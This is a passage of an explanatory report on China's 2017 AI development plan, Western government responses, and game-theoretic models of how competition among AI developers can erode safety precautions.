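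### Local officials, national champions and the army

The cover notice of China's State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) asks every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan carefully. Much of the plan's purpose was to reach these officials. Laskai explains in *Beijing's AI Strategy* that Beijing issues such documents to let officials at all levels know what the leadership considers a priority. Officials mostly knew already that AI was a priority. A month before the plan came out, the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund.

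Laskai suspects that the plan also served the interests of the science ministry, which had been losing influence to other agencies and to the academies. The ministry gained the new office that would carry out the plan with 15 other agencies. The industry ministry issued its own AI plan in December, which Ding saw as a sign of infighting.

Cities and provinces joined in. Shanghai published its own plan in November and signed agreements with 15 AI organisations in December. Beijing announced an AI industrial park, and a development zone in Wuhan promised 200 million yuan a year. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes localities using subsidies to compete to become the national AI hub. Local governments were thus competing mainly with each other rather than with America. The paper also notes that governments in China had been creating an average of 238 venture-capital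 funds a year since 2013, so the plan could direct existing money towards AI without new funding channels.

In November the science ministry named four companies as a "national team" and gave each a field in which to build a platform that other firms could use:

- Baidu had self-driving vehicles.
- Alibaba had "city brains", systems that manage traffic and other urban services.
- Tencent had medical imaging.
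- iFlytek had speech recognition.

All four companies were already working on these things, and the New America essay remarks that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. Still, it is awkward for a government to discipline a national champion in a field with safety rules, such as Baidu in self-driving cars.

The same month, the ministry appointed an advisory committee of 27 under Pan Yunhe, who had written the "AI 2.0" paper. The members' listed specialities include robotics, immunology, urban planning and farming. The closest to AI safety is cybersecurity, listed for one member.

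The plan's section on "military-civilian integration" calls for companies, universities and the armed forces to share research, standards and equipment. It lists command, war-gaming and weapons as uses, and says AI technology of every kind should be "quickly embedded" in defence. It does not mention testing weapons or keeping people in charge of them. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) had three organisations in the office that was to carry out the plan. Elsa Kania, another of the translators, thought that moving a technology from civilian to military use might not be straightforward.

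### What the plan has on safety, ethics and law

According to Ding, the State Council had not set out AI safety measures before the plan. The plan's opening part lists possible harms, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations. The plan promises to minimise risk and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Its three stages have legal as well as industrial goals. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a body of AI law and an ability to assess and control AI's risks by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030.

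The plan called for supervision of an algorithm's design as well as the finished product, and for designers to be held accountable. It also called for ways to measure a system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why it does what it does). One of its five planned support platforms was partly for testing the security of algorithms. China also promised to work with other countries on "robot alienation", which presumably means machines turning against human purposes. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the plan's translators, thought this attention to rules was unusually farsighted.

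"Controllable" is ambiguous, however. It could mean that engineers can stop a system that misbehaves, that the state can control how people use it, or that China doesn't depend on foreigners for it. Chinese officials had used the phrase "secure and controllable" in the last sense when they discussed foreign computer equipment. The ordinary Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so English readers can easily overestimate how much the plan's drafters wrote about accidents. The drafters wrote that supervision should focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, neither of which concerns system failures.

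The plan gives far more weight to speed than to safety. Its six main tasks cover research, industry, public services, the military, infrastructure and megaprojects. Safety appears mainly in two of the six supporting measures near the end. The plan sets output targets in yuan for the industry, but no safety goal has a number or a test that a product must pass. Where the plan connects safety with speed, it tends to treat safety as a way to move faster. It calls for safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots soon, "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". This is reasonable, since companies often hold back a product when they don't know who will be liable for it. But regulators will find it hard to block cars under rules written to get them on the road.

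A column in the South China Morning Post, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, argued that because America and Russia were in the race for superintelligence, Beijing had to compete even at the risk of creating something it could not control. The plan does not address this trade-off and is written as if China could have both rapid development and control.

### The action plan of December 2017

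On 12 December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a three-year action plan that set specific targets for some of these ambitions. Ding reports that the ministry consulted 30 leading companies on the indicators. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Chinese systems were to recognise speech with 96% accuracy by 2020 and translate between Chinese and English with at least 85% accuracy. Face recognition systems were to detect over 97% of faces in busy scenes and identify over 90% correctly. Chips for training neural networks were to reach 128 trillion calculations a second.

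Numerical targets like these are easier to check than a promise to lead the world, though not all of them make sense. A medical-imaging system was to detect more than 95% of certain common diseases and miss fewer than 1% of cases. If both figures describe the same patients, the first is redundant, because missing fewer than 1% of cases means detecting more than 99%.

The action plan did more for product safety than the New Generation Plan had. Its error limit for a diagnostic system is a kind of safety standard, and it called for consumer drones that could avoid controlled airspace automatically. The ministry also wanted an independent service to test the safety and reliability of important products by 2020, and it planned to subsidise insurance for companies that used new equipment. But the plan left out ethics and mentioned law only in a sentence about research to help the industry develop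 healthily. Roughly as one would expect from a ministry of industry, it had narrowed safety to whether the product works.

### The American response

The Obama administration published its own AI research plan in October 2016, nine months before China's. One of its seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure, and another dealt with AI's ethical and legal effects. A companion report that month called for attention to safety and fairness, and a third report, in December, was about jobs. The White House put government spending on unclassified AI research at about $1 billion a year, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S*.

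The new administration did little with these reports. President Trump's first budget proposed cuts to science, and the White House science office had no director until 2019. Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, said in March 2017 that AI would not take over American jobs for 50 or 100 years. Trump issued his own AI strategy in February 2019. Interest in the 2016 reports, including their safety parts, began to fade before China published its plan, more because of the US election than because of China.

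Others were less calm. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, Allen warned that the United States might lose without new money and a strategy. On 1 November, at a conference in Washington, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, gave the forecast that journalists quoted most. He said that China would catch up with America by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt said he got this from the Chinese government, and his dates match the New Generation Plan's, so the forecast was not an independent estimate, although many readers took it for one. It also went further than the plan, under which China would lead in only some technologies by 2025.

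Schmidt and Robert Work, until recently the deputy defence secretary, urged the government to respond with a national strategy. A December commentary in Defense One (2017) described billions in Chinese research money and a growing number of local governments behind the plan. Ding later told the Future of Life Institute that important actors would treat China as a bogeyman or a Sputnik-style wake-up call even if its abilities had been exaggerated.

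The best-known remark of the year came from Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren on 1 September that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He received less attention for adding that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew. Three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he thought national competition for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He was worried about war, and that machines might start one, rather than about developers skimping on testing.

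The US government's measures mostly concerned the ownership of technology. In August the US trade representative opened an investigation into whether China was obtaining American technology by coercion or theft, which led to tariffs the following year. In September Trump blocked a Chinese-backed purchase of Lattice, a maker of reprogrammable chips. In November members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to widen the government's power to review foreign investments, and it became law in August 2018. Creemers and colleagues had noticed in the summer that Chinese stakes in Californian AI start-ups were contributing to the debate over foreign investment, and the New Generation Plan encouraged such purchases. None of these US measures added or removed a requirement to make AI systems safer.

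### Project Maven and the study of the Chinese army

Project Maven is the clearest case of American haste in 2017. Robert Work set it up while still at the Pentagon, to use AI to pick out objects in drone video because analysts could not keep up with the footage. He wrote that the department had to "move much faster" and needed AI to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors. The first software reached operators in the Middle East by the end of the year. Google supplied some of the technology, but after its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract.

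Work signed the memorandum on 26 April 2017, a month before Wuzhen and almost three months before the New Generation Plan appeared, so neither event can have prompted it. By his own account, foreign rivals in general did, which is better evidence of motive than most cases offer. But the case does not show that he dropped any precaution. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which required senior officials to review them and commanders to exercise human judgement over the use of force, remained in effect. Maven in any case flagged objects for analysts and did not fire weapons.

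In November the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first long Western study of the Chinese military's thinking on AI. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) draws on Chinese military writings and takes its title from the idea of some PLA strategists that combat may one day move too fast for human decisions. Keeping a person in control would then be a handicap, which is the racing argument applied to combat. These writings were strategists' articles, however, not orders. Ding, who discusses the study, notes that the PLA had not settled its views, that much of the Chinese literature was speculative, and that most of it referred to the Pentagon's own research agency.

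### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Other Western governments wrote strategies in 2017 but talked less about China. Canada announced its strategy in March, four months before the New Generation Plan, with C$125 million for researchers and for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. It included work on AI's ethical, legal and economic effects but no programme on technical safety.

The British government had commissioned an AI review from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive. It came out in October and was mostly about skills and access to data. In November the government promised a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to make sure that new uses of data and AI were safe and ethical.

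The European Parliament had gone furthest in February, when it asked for laws on robots that would settle who pays for the damage they cause. It attached a code recommending that designers include a way to switch robots off. In October the EU's heads of government asked the European Commission for an AI strategy, calling for both a "sense of urgency" and high ethical standards. The Commission published one in April 2018, in which it said Europe was investing less than America and Asia, and promised more money and ethical guidelines.

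Safety appears in the American reports of 2016, the British promise, the European documents and the Chinese plan, but not in the American measures that responded directly to China. There is an innocent explanation, since a trade investigation is not the place to set safety rules. But the people in Washington who took China most seriously seldom asked for safety measures when they asked for money, talent and protection.

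### Whether anyone gave up a safeguard

The four questions have mixed answers for the New Generation Plan. The rival was foreign, and the plan cites international competition as a reason for acting, so the evidence for a link includes a document, not just timing. Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a period of minimal regulation, which they attribute partly to the newness of the technology and partly to a belief that China had to develop quickly to stay competitive.

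It is hard to identify a precaution that China abandoned, because it had few AI-specific rules to relax in 2017. The State Council thought a body of AI law necessary but gave itself until 2025 to begin one, by which time the core industry was to have grown more than twentyfold. This delay comes close to cutting corners, but nobody had promised the law any sooner, and writing detailed rules for a technology that hardly exists yet is also risky. The fairest conclusion is that rivalry with America helped to put development ahead of regulation in China, without removing any existing safeguard.

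The United States did not lower its safeguards in response either. It had hardly any for AI, and the agencies that had them, such as the Pentagon, kept them.

### How the targets turned out

China met the plan's output targets for 2020 and 2025. Chinese estimates of the core AI industry's output in 2020 range from about 150 billion yuan to twice that, so even the lowest roughly meets that year's target. Officials put the 2025 figure at more than a trillion yuan, over twice that year's target and as much as the plan had projected for 2030. These totals are weak evidence of technological progress, however, because core AI had no fixed definition and officials with targets to meet have a strong incentive to count generously.

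China appeared at first to have met its technical goal for 2020. Singer and Sheehan report that by the early 2020s many in the Communist Party believed China had largely caught up with America in important areas and perhaps passed it. There was some basis for this belief, since Chinese firms dominated the world market for face recognition and China published more AI research than any other country. But when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it became clear that China was behind in the kind of AI that now mattered most. The New Generation Plan had listed language processing last among eight key technologies and had placed rather more emphasis on swarm intelligence.

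The plan's goal for 2025, to lead in some technologies and uses, was modest and easy to meet. Singer and Sheehan judge that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, put Chinese models at the global frontier. An article in American Affairs argues that commentators overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but it also describes the United States and China as the only countries able to compete at the frontier. China still had the weakness in high-end chips that the plan had identified. When Washington restricted sales of advanced processors in October 2022, the controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, but the damage was modest, largely because Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied.

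China did more to meet the plan's legal targets than their vague wording and place at the back of the plan suggested. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes and chatbots in 2023, and it required companies to register their algorithms. By 2025 the state was also setting standards for evaluating models and for their safety and ethics, according to Johnson (2025). The early rules were mainly about information, so they made AI "controllable" in the political sense first. Singer and Sheehan found that regulators cared most about what people would read and watch, and that some provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

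Schmidt's forecast has held up less well than the plan he took it from. China had not caught up by 2020 in the technology that would soon dominate the field, as its own leaders concluded two years later. By 2025 it was competing at the frontier, but Singer and Sheehan do not put it ahead. His third date, 2030, is still to come. He was closer than his critics in taking Chinese competition seriously. As late as 2015, according to the Belfer Center, the heads of the big American technology companies had ranked their Chinese competitors in the third tier, alongside the French and the Germans.

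## The 2013 model of developers racing at the expense of safety

In October 2013, almost four years before China published its plan, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued an eight-page report containing the mathematical argument that racing erodes safety. In the report, *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams, which could be companies or countries, trying to build the first truly powerful AI, and work out how much safety each would give up to get there first.

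### The rules

The model has *n* teams, each with a capability *c*, which represents how fast its talent and money would let it work if it took no precautions. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so total safety lowers the score by one point. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

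The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds safely instead. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds safely, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, points out that the disaster could be something less than the end of the world, such as an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, as long as every team lost the whole prize.

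How much skimping on safety helps a team depends on µ. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by 3.3 points on average, more than three times the most a team could gain by skimping, so skimping seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any equally careful rival by giving up a tenth of total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this under three different assumptions about what the teams know.

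### Nobody knows how strong anyone is

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team could be unsure of its own capability because AI researchers knew what money and staff they had but not how hard a powerful AI would be to build. Since the teams are in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε (epsilon).

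1. The cut turns a loss into a win only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. The probability of that is ε/µ. (With more teams there are more rivals who might be just ahead, but it is less likely that nobody else is further ahead, and the two effects cancel.)
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Winning instead of losing therefore gains it *se*, and the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/µ.
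3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
4. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, the formula gives 1 or more. Safety can't exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team at total safety gains 0.01 and loses 0.005 by cutting its safety level by 0.01, so both teams make the cut. At a safety level of 0.8, the same cut gains 0.008 and still loses 0.005. The teams stop cutting at 0.5, where the gain has also fallen to 0.005. The chance of a disaster is then 50%. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but its expected value from the race has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25.

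### Teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It beats them all with probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A cut of ε now lets it overtake rivals who are slightly abler. Abler teams also choose more safety, so scores rise more slowly than capability, and the cut reaches rivals who are up to ε/(1 − *s*′) abler, where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Balancing gain against cost as before gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′). The solution is a straight line:

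*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

Weak teams take bigger risks because reducing safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom expects to win. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2.

In the third version, every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on Δ (delta), its lead in capability over the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must be less safe by more than Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which holds up to a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would overtake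 it. If Δ is greater than *e*, the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken.

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities that the teams might be randomly assigned. With private knowledge, it is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ is below *en* − *e* + 1. With public knowledge, it is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is at most *e*. If µ is larger than *e*, the public-knowledge risk is higher than this formula gives by (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), because the formula would otherwise give leaders who are very far ahead a safety level above 1.

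These formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI developers. What matters is which way they move.

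### Hostility, narrow leads and new entrants

If people in Washington and Beijing come to see each other's success as a disaster, a laboratory that shares its government's view will act like a team with high enmity (*e*) in the model. For two teams that know each other's strength, the risk rises from 42% to 67% as enmity goes from 0.5 to 1. Two teams that know neither's strength take full precautions until enmity passes 0.5, after which the risk climbs quickly, to 33% at 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

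In the model, a narrow lead is dangerous when everyone can see it. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a margin of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one with a margin of 0.1 chooses 0.1 and so runs a 90% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the first leader's risk but only lowers the second's to 80%. So if China and America were drawing level in AI, as many people said in 2017, the model would predict more danger even if relations stayed the same.

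Adding teams usually increases the risk, partly because it narrows the gap between the best two. When µ = 1, that gap averages a third of a point with two teams and a sixth with five, which is why the risk rises from 67% to 83% between the first and third rows of the last column. To reduce the risk, Armstrong and colleagues propose encouraging teams to merge.

Adding teams instead lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

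### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If a team learns only its own capability, and it is the highest possible, µ, the team chooses a safety level of µ/(*en* − *e* + 1). Because *e* is never more than 1, this is no higher than the µ/(*en*) it would have chosen without knowing. A team that learns its capability is lower than µ takes more risk.

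Enmity then determines whether it is better or worse for teams to learn about their rivals. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge cuts the risk from 56% to 42%. In a quarter of such races, the leader is more than half a point ahead, knows it, and takes full precautions. A leader who knew only its own capability would have to allow for a close rival even when there was none, and its safety level could never exceed 0.67.

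At an enmity of 1 that benefit disappears, because a leader would need a margin of a full point to be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues write that private knowledge is safer here, but in the table it is only as safe as public knowledge until µ exceeds 1. With two teams and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if they know both. The risk is lower under private knowledge because a disaster then requires both teams to be weak, which is rare when µ is high, whereas under public knowledge they only need to be close in capability.

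According to the formulas, secrecy is better when enmity is high. But "Racing to the Precipice" also calls for more trust, and acknowledges that secrecy gets in the way of it.

### How well the assumptions fit

In this model, a team with no rival would always choose total safety, since it would lose nothing by taking precautions. The model's assumptions therefore make competition the source of all the danger. The model shows how competition could erode safety and what would make that worse, but it can't be evidence that competition has done so. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, whereas a real company may underestimate the danger and be careless even without a competitor.

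Under the score *c* − *s*, more safety always slows a team down. That seems right for a long test at the end of a project or a delay for outside review, but it is often wrong for engineering in general, because testing also helps developers find out why their product doesn't work. The model also leaves out customers, who might prefer a safer product. If some precautions speed up development or attract customers, teams will take them whatever their rivals do. The argument then applies only to the remaining precautions, not to safety as a whole. But these may include the ones that prevent rare disasters, and a company is unlikely to learn about those risks from complaints.

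The model also has a single winner, and only the winner's safety matters. When several firms sell similar products, any of them can cause an accident, not just the leader, so in this respect the model may understate the risk. But most accidents with such products don't make every firm lose the whole prize. If rivals survive a disaster, coming second is less bad than in the model, and teams have less reason to cut corners. The model therefore fits the race for a decisive technology much better than it fits the market for self-driving cars or translation software.

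The model gives all teams the same enmity towards all others, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to separate foreign from domestic rivals. An American laboratory might have an enmity of 0.3 towards another American laboratory and 0.9 towards a Chinese one, but the model cannot represent this difference. High enmity also need not involve hostility. A start-up that would go bankrupt if either a rival won or its own product caused a disaster has an enmity of 1, even if its founder and the rival's founder are friends. A high *e* can therefore come from nationalism or commercial desperation, and the resulting risk is the same.

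In the model, teams choose their safety level once and then find out who won. Real developers can watch each other for years, respond to what they see and learn from small accidents. Armstrong and colleagues defend this simplification by describing a process in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by cutting further. But repeated contact also lets teams reward restraint, and later models allow for this. In a footnote, they list other refinements they left out, such as levels of enmity that differ between teams and uncertain information about rivals. In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added that the results would be a guide to safer development if they held in more realistic models.

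Finally, nobody in the model can check another team's precautions or make a deal. Both teams in the first example would prefer total safety for both, but can't get it because neither can hold the other to a promise. "Racing to the Precipice" mentions agreements as a way out. Bova and colleagues calculate what one kind might achieve, in which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose two teams know each other's strength, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1. Each pledges half the prize and regards money spent on those causes as half as bad as a disaster. In Bova and colleagues' formulas, the pledge lowers the effective enmity to two-thirds and the risk of disaster from 67% to 52%. Each team's expected value rises from 0.17 to 0.24, even though the winner gives away half its prize, because disaster is less likely.

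The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so none has to commit before the others. Enforcement is harder, because a company that had built such a powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts. If the signatories were in California and Shenzhen, it would also be unclear which courts had the power to enforce the winner's pledge.

### The worry in 2017

The same concern reached a much larger group of researchers at the Asilomar conference in January 2017. The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Race Avoidance", is about corner-cutting. The eighteenth principle is about an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

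The organisers surveyed people before the conference, had small groups revise the draft there, and then polled everyone on the results. Every principle in the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). This agreement is weak evidence that developers would follow the principles, because in the 2013 model every team would vote for everyone to be safe and then cut its own precautions. Under the race-avoidance principle, teams should cooperate, but it doesn't specify who would set the standards or check that teams followed them.

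Some of the people Conn interviewed that summer saw the difficulty. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, agreed with the principle but thought it would be hard to police. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries or corporations with a stake in secrecy. Another philosopher, Patrick Lin, thought AI researchers would first have to develop a common culture, which they lacked because they came from so many fields. None of them described a team that had dropped a precaution.

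According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom, one of the model's three authors, spoke at Asilomar about openness, a practice that most AI researchers were proud of. In May 2017 the journal Global Policy published his article on the subject, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and gave away software for building AI programs. Bostrom thought that this was mostly good for society in the short run, but he worried about the last stage of a race to superintelligence. Teams that shared algorithms would differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the leader's margin would be small.

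A small lead could rule out two kinds of precaution. The first is a pause. Bostrom imagines a leader whose AI is fully working but needs another six months before anyone can be sure of controlling it. A leader who is a year ahead can wait that long, but one who is two months ahead would lose the lead to a less careful rival. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. The second is any precaution that makes the AI less effective. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a big lead could use it without falling behind.

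Openness in Bostrom's sense differs from information in the 2013 model. Publishing an algorithm helps rivals catch up, whereas information in the model only lets a team learn how close its rivals are. In the model's terms, openness shrinks Δ and increases *n*, and both changes usually raise the risk. A company could in principle keep its algorithms secret and still let outsiders inspect its safety work, and Bostrom favours something like this. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good in the long run as well.

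Bostrom also takes the case for openness seriously. Openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, which was Elon Musk's stated reason for helping to found OpenAI. But Bostrom doubts that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check, as some people hope, because AIs built from the same published code might all share the same flaw.

GoodAI, a Prague company founded by the video game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, was trying to build general AI and wanted to stop the race from becoming dangerous. In May 2017 it hosted a small workshop, whose report, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), borrowed its title from the 2013 model. Among other things, the report suggested an "AI safety helpline" that any developer could consult anonymously, without revealing what it was working on. This fits the model rather well,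 because the helpline would spread knowledge about safety without telling developers how far ahead or behind their rivals were.

Participants in a second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October, were less sure of the premise. The group, which included one person from Peking University, discussed whether a race was bad at all, since competition also helps people focus and brings out the best solutions. The report by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership adopts the working assumption that the 2017 race was for gradually better narrow AI and the talent to build it, and that the winner would not take all. It puts a widely recognised winner-takes-all race possibly 15 years away. If that was right, the race described in the 2013 model had not started, and enmity among AI companies in 2017 should have been well below 1.

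The company had planned a prize for ideas on "AI race avoidance", but after the Tokyo workshop it looked for a better name because the organisers now wanted to guide the race rather than prevent it. On 18 January, Rosa (2018) announced $15,000 in prizes in *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*. He warned that developers might neglect safety procedures or agreements so that they could use AI sooner, and that only a few people might share in its benefits. The advisory board included people from Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Tencent's chief representative in Europe. Two days before the Tokyo workshop, Alibaba had said it would spend about a million times as much as the prize money on research.

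Entries closed in May 2018. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, three entries received $3,000 each and three more received $2,000 each. One of the winners was Ehrik Aldana's theory of how countries might coordinate on AI. The runners-up included a plan for developers to regulate themselves and another for a guild of AI engineers. The judges scored entries on impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. Under acceptance, they considered how likely developers were to pledge publicly to follow a proposal. They did not separately score whether a developer would still have a reason to keep that pledge once a rival was close behind, which is the central problem in the 2013 model.

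## Later models of the race, and an experiment with human players

Whether a developer keeps a promise to be careful depends partly on whether it would gain by skimping on safety while its rival is careful. In the 2013 model it would, unless the teams' capabilities differ widely. Later models change its assumptions. In some of them, a developer still does better by skimping, whatever its rival does. In others, it does better by being careful as long as its rival is careful, but neither can be sure that the other will be.

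### Customers, courts and trust

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by three OpenAI researchers, also considers customers, courts and regulators, which make carelessness expensive in most industries. The researchers expected them to have less effect in AI, because buyers can't judge how safe a complex program is and because some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, as when a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. Safety then becomes a collective action problem, like the one facing the two pizza shops.

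The argument depends on speed being valuable, and the researchers admit that it may not be. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some business scholars think that latecomers often do better. The researchers also doubt that the race has a finishing line. In an endless race to stay ahead, companies still hurry when the gap is small, but a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

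"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains if every company is careful, small losses for a company that is careful alone, little advantage in being careless alone, and large losses if every company is careless. The last four are payoffs, and trust can be treated as the probability that a rival will be careful. Suppose a company earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 12 if it alone cuts corners, 2 if only the rival does, and 5 if both do. Cutting corners earns more whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference. Suppose instead that customers leave a company that cuts corners alone, so that it earns 8 rather than 12. Being careful is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. Conferences and pledges can build trust, but trust helps only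 after something else has reduced the reward for cutting corners alone.

### When careless developers get copied

*To regulate or not* models a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well, whereas the teams in the 2013 model calculate their best move. Each round of a race brings a small benefit, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize. Careful developers move at speed 1 and careless ones at a higher speed, *s*, but a careless developer loses everything with probability *p*. A third type starts carefully and then copies its opponent's last move.

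If the race is short, the prize matters far more than anything developers earn along the way, and two comparisons determine the outcome. Payoffs are measured in units of what a careful developer earns when it shares the prize with another careful developer.

1. Two careless developers finish *s* times as fast, so each earns *s* units in the same time, provided it avoids a setback. On average that is *s*(1 − *p*). All developers are therefore better off being careful if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
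2. To see which type spreads, suppose a developer is as likely to meet one type as the other. A careful developer earns 1 against its own type and nothing against a careless one, which beats it to the prize. A careless developer wins the whole prize from a careful one, worth 2*s*, and shares it with its own type for another *s*, a total of 3*s*(1 − *p*). Careful behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

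If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without a regulator. Between the two thresholds, they would all be better off careful but carelessness spreads anyway, so a rule that enforces precautions helps. Below 33%, such a rule does harm, because developers lose more from the delay than they would from setbacks. The range in which a rule helps is wider with more than two developers, because one careless developer can beat all the others.

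In a long race, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, so careful behaviour spreads more easily. But when the risk is fairly low, developers may stay careful even though they would earn more by taking chances, and closer monitoring then lowers their earnings further.

"Harm" here means a lower average payoff for the developers. This measure leaves out bystanders, and including them would change the thresholds. If every setback also caused bystanders a loss equal to what a careful developer earns, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to 20%. The model gives a good reason to find out how risky a technology is before regulating it, but a regulator who used the thresholds unadjusted would permit too much.

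### States, and a disaster worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to use a dangerous military technology, where a small lead may only slightly improve the chance of victory. They find that the race usually becomes more dangerous as a small lead becomes more decisive. This makes sense because each safety shortcut then adds more to a state's chance of winning.

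In the 2013 model, the fiercest enemies regard defeat as just as bad as a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be much worse than defeat. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which removes the risk.

In a simplified case, the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and a state that races while the other pauses is certain to finish first. Victory is worth 1, so if both pause, each state's even chance of eventually winning is worth 0.5. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, racing against a paused rival is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. The pause therefore holds if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If the racing state would finish first only nine times in ten, a catastrophe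 about twice as bad as victory is good is enough. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that uncertainty about who would win makes a pause possible.

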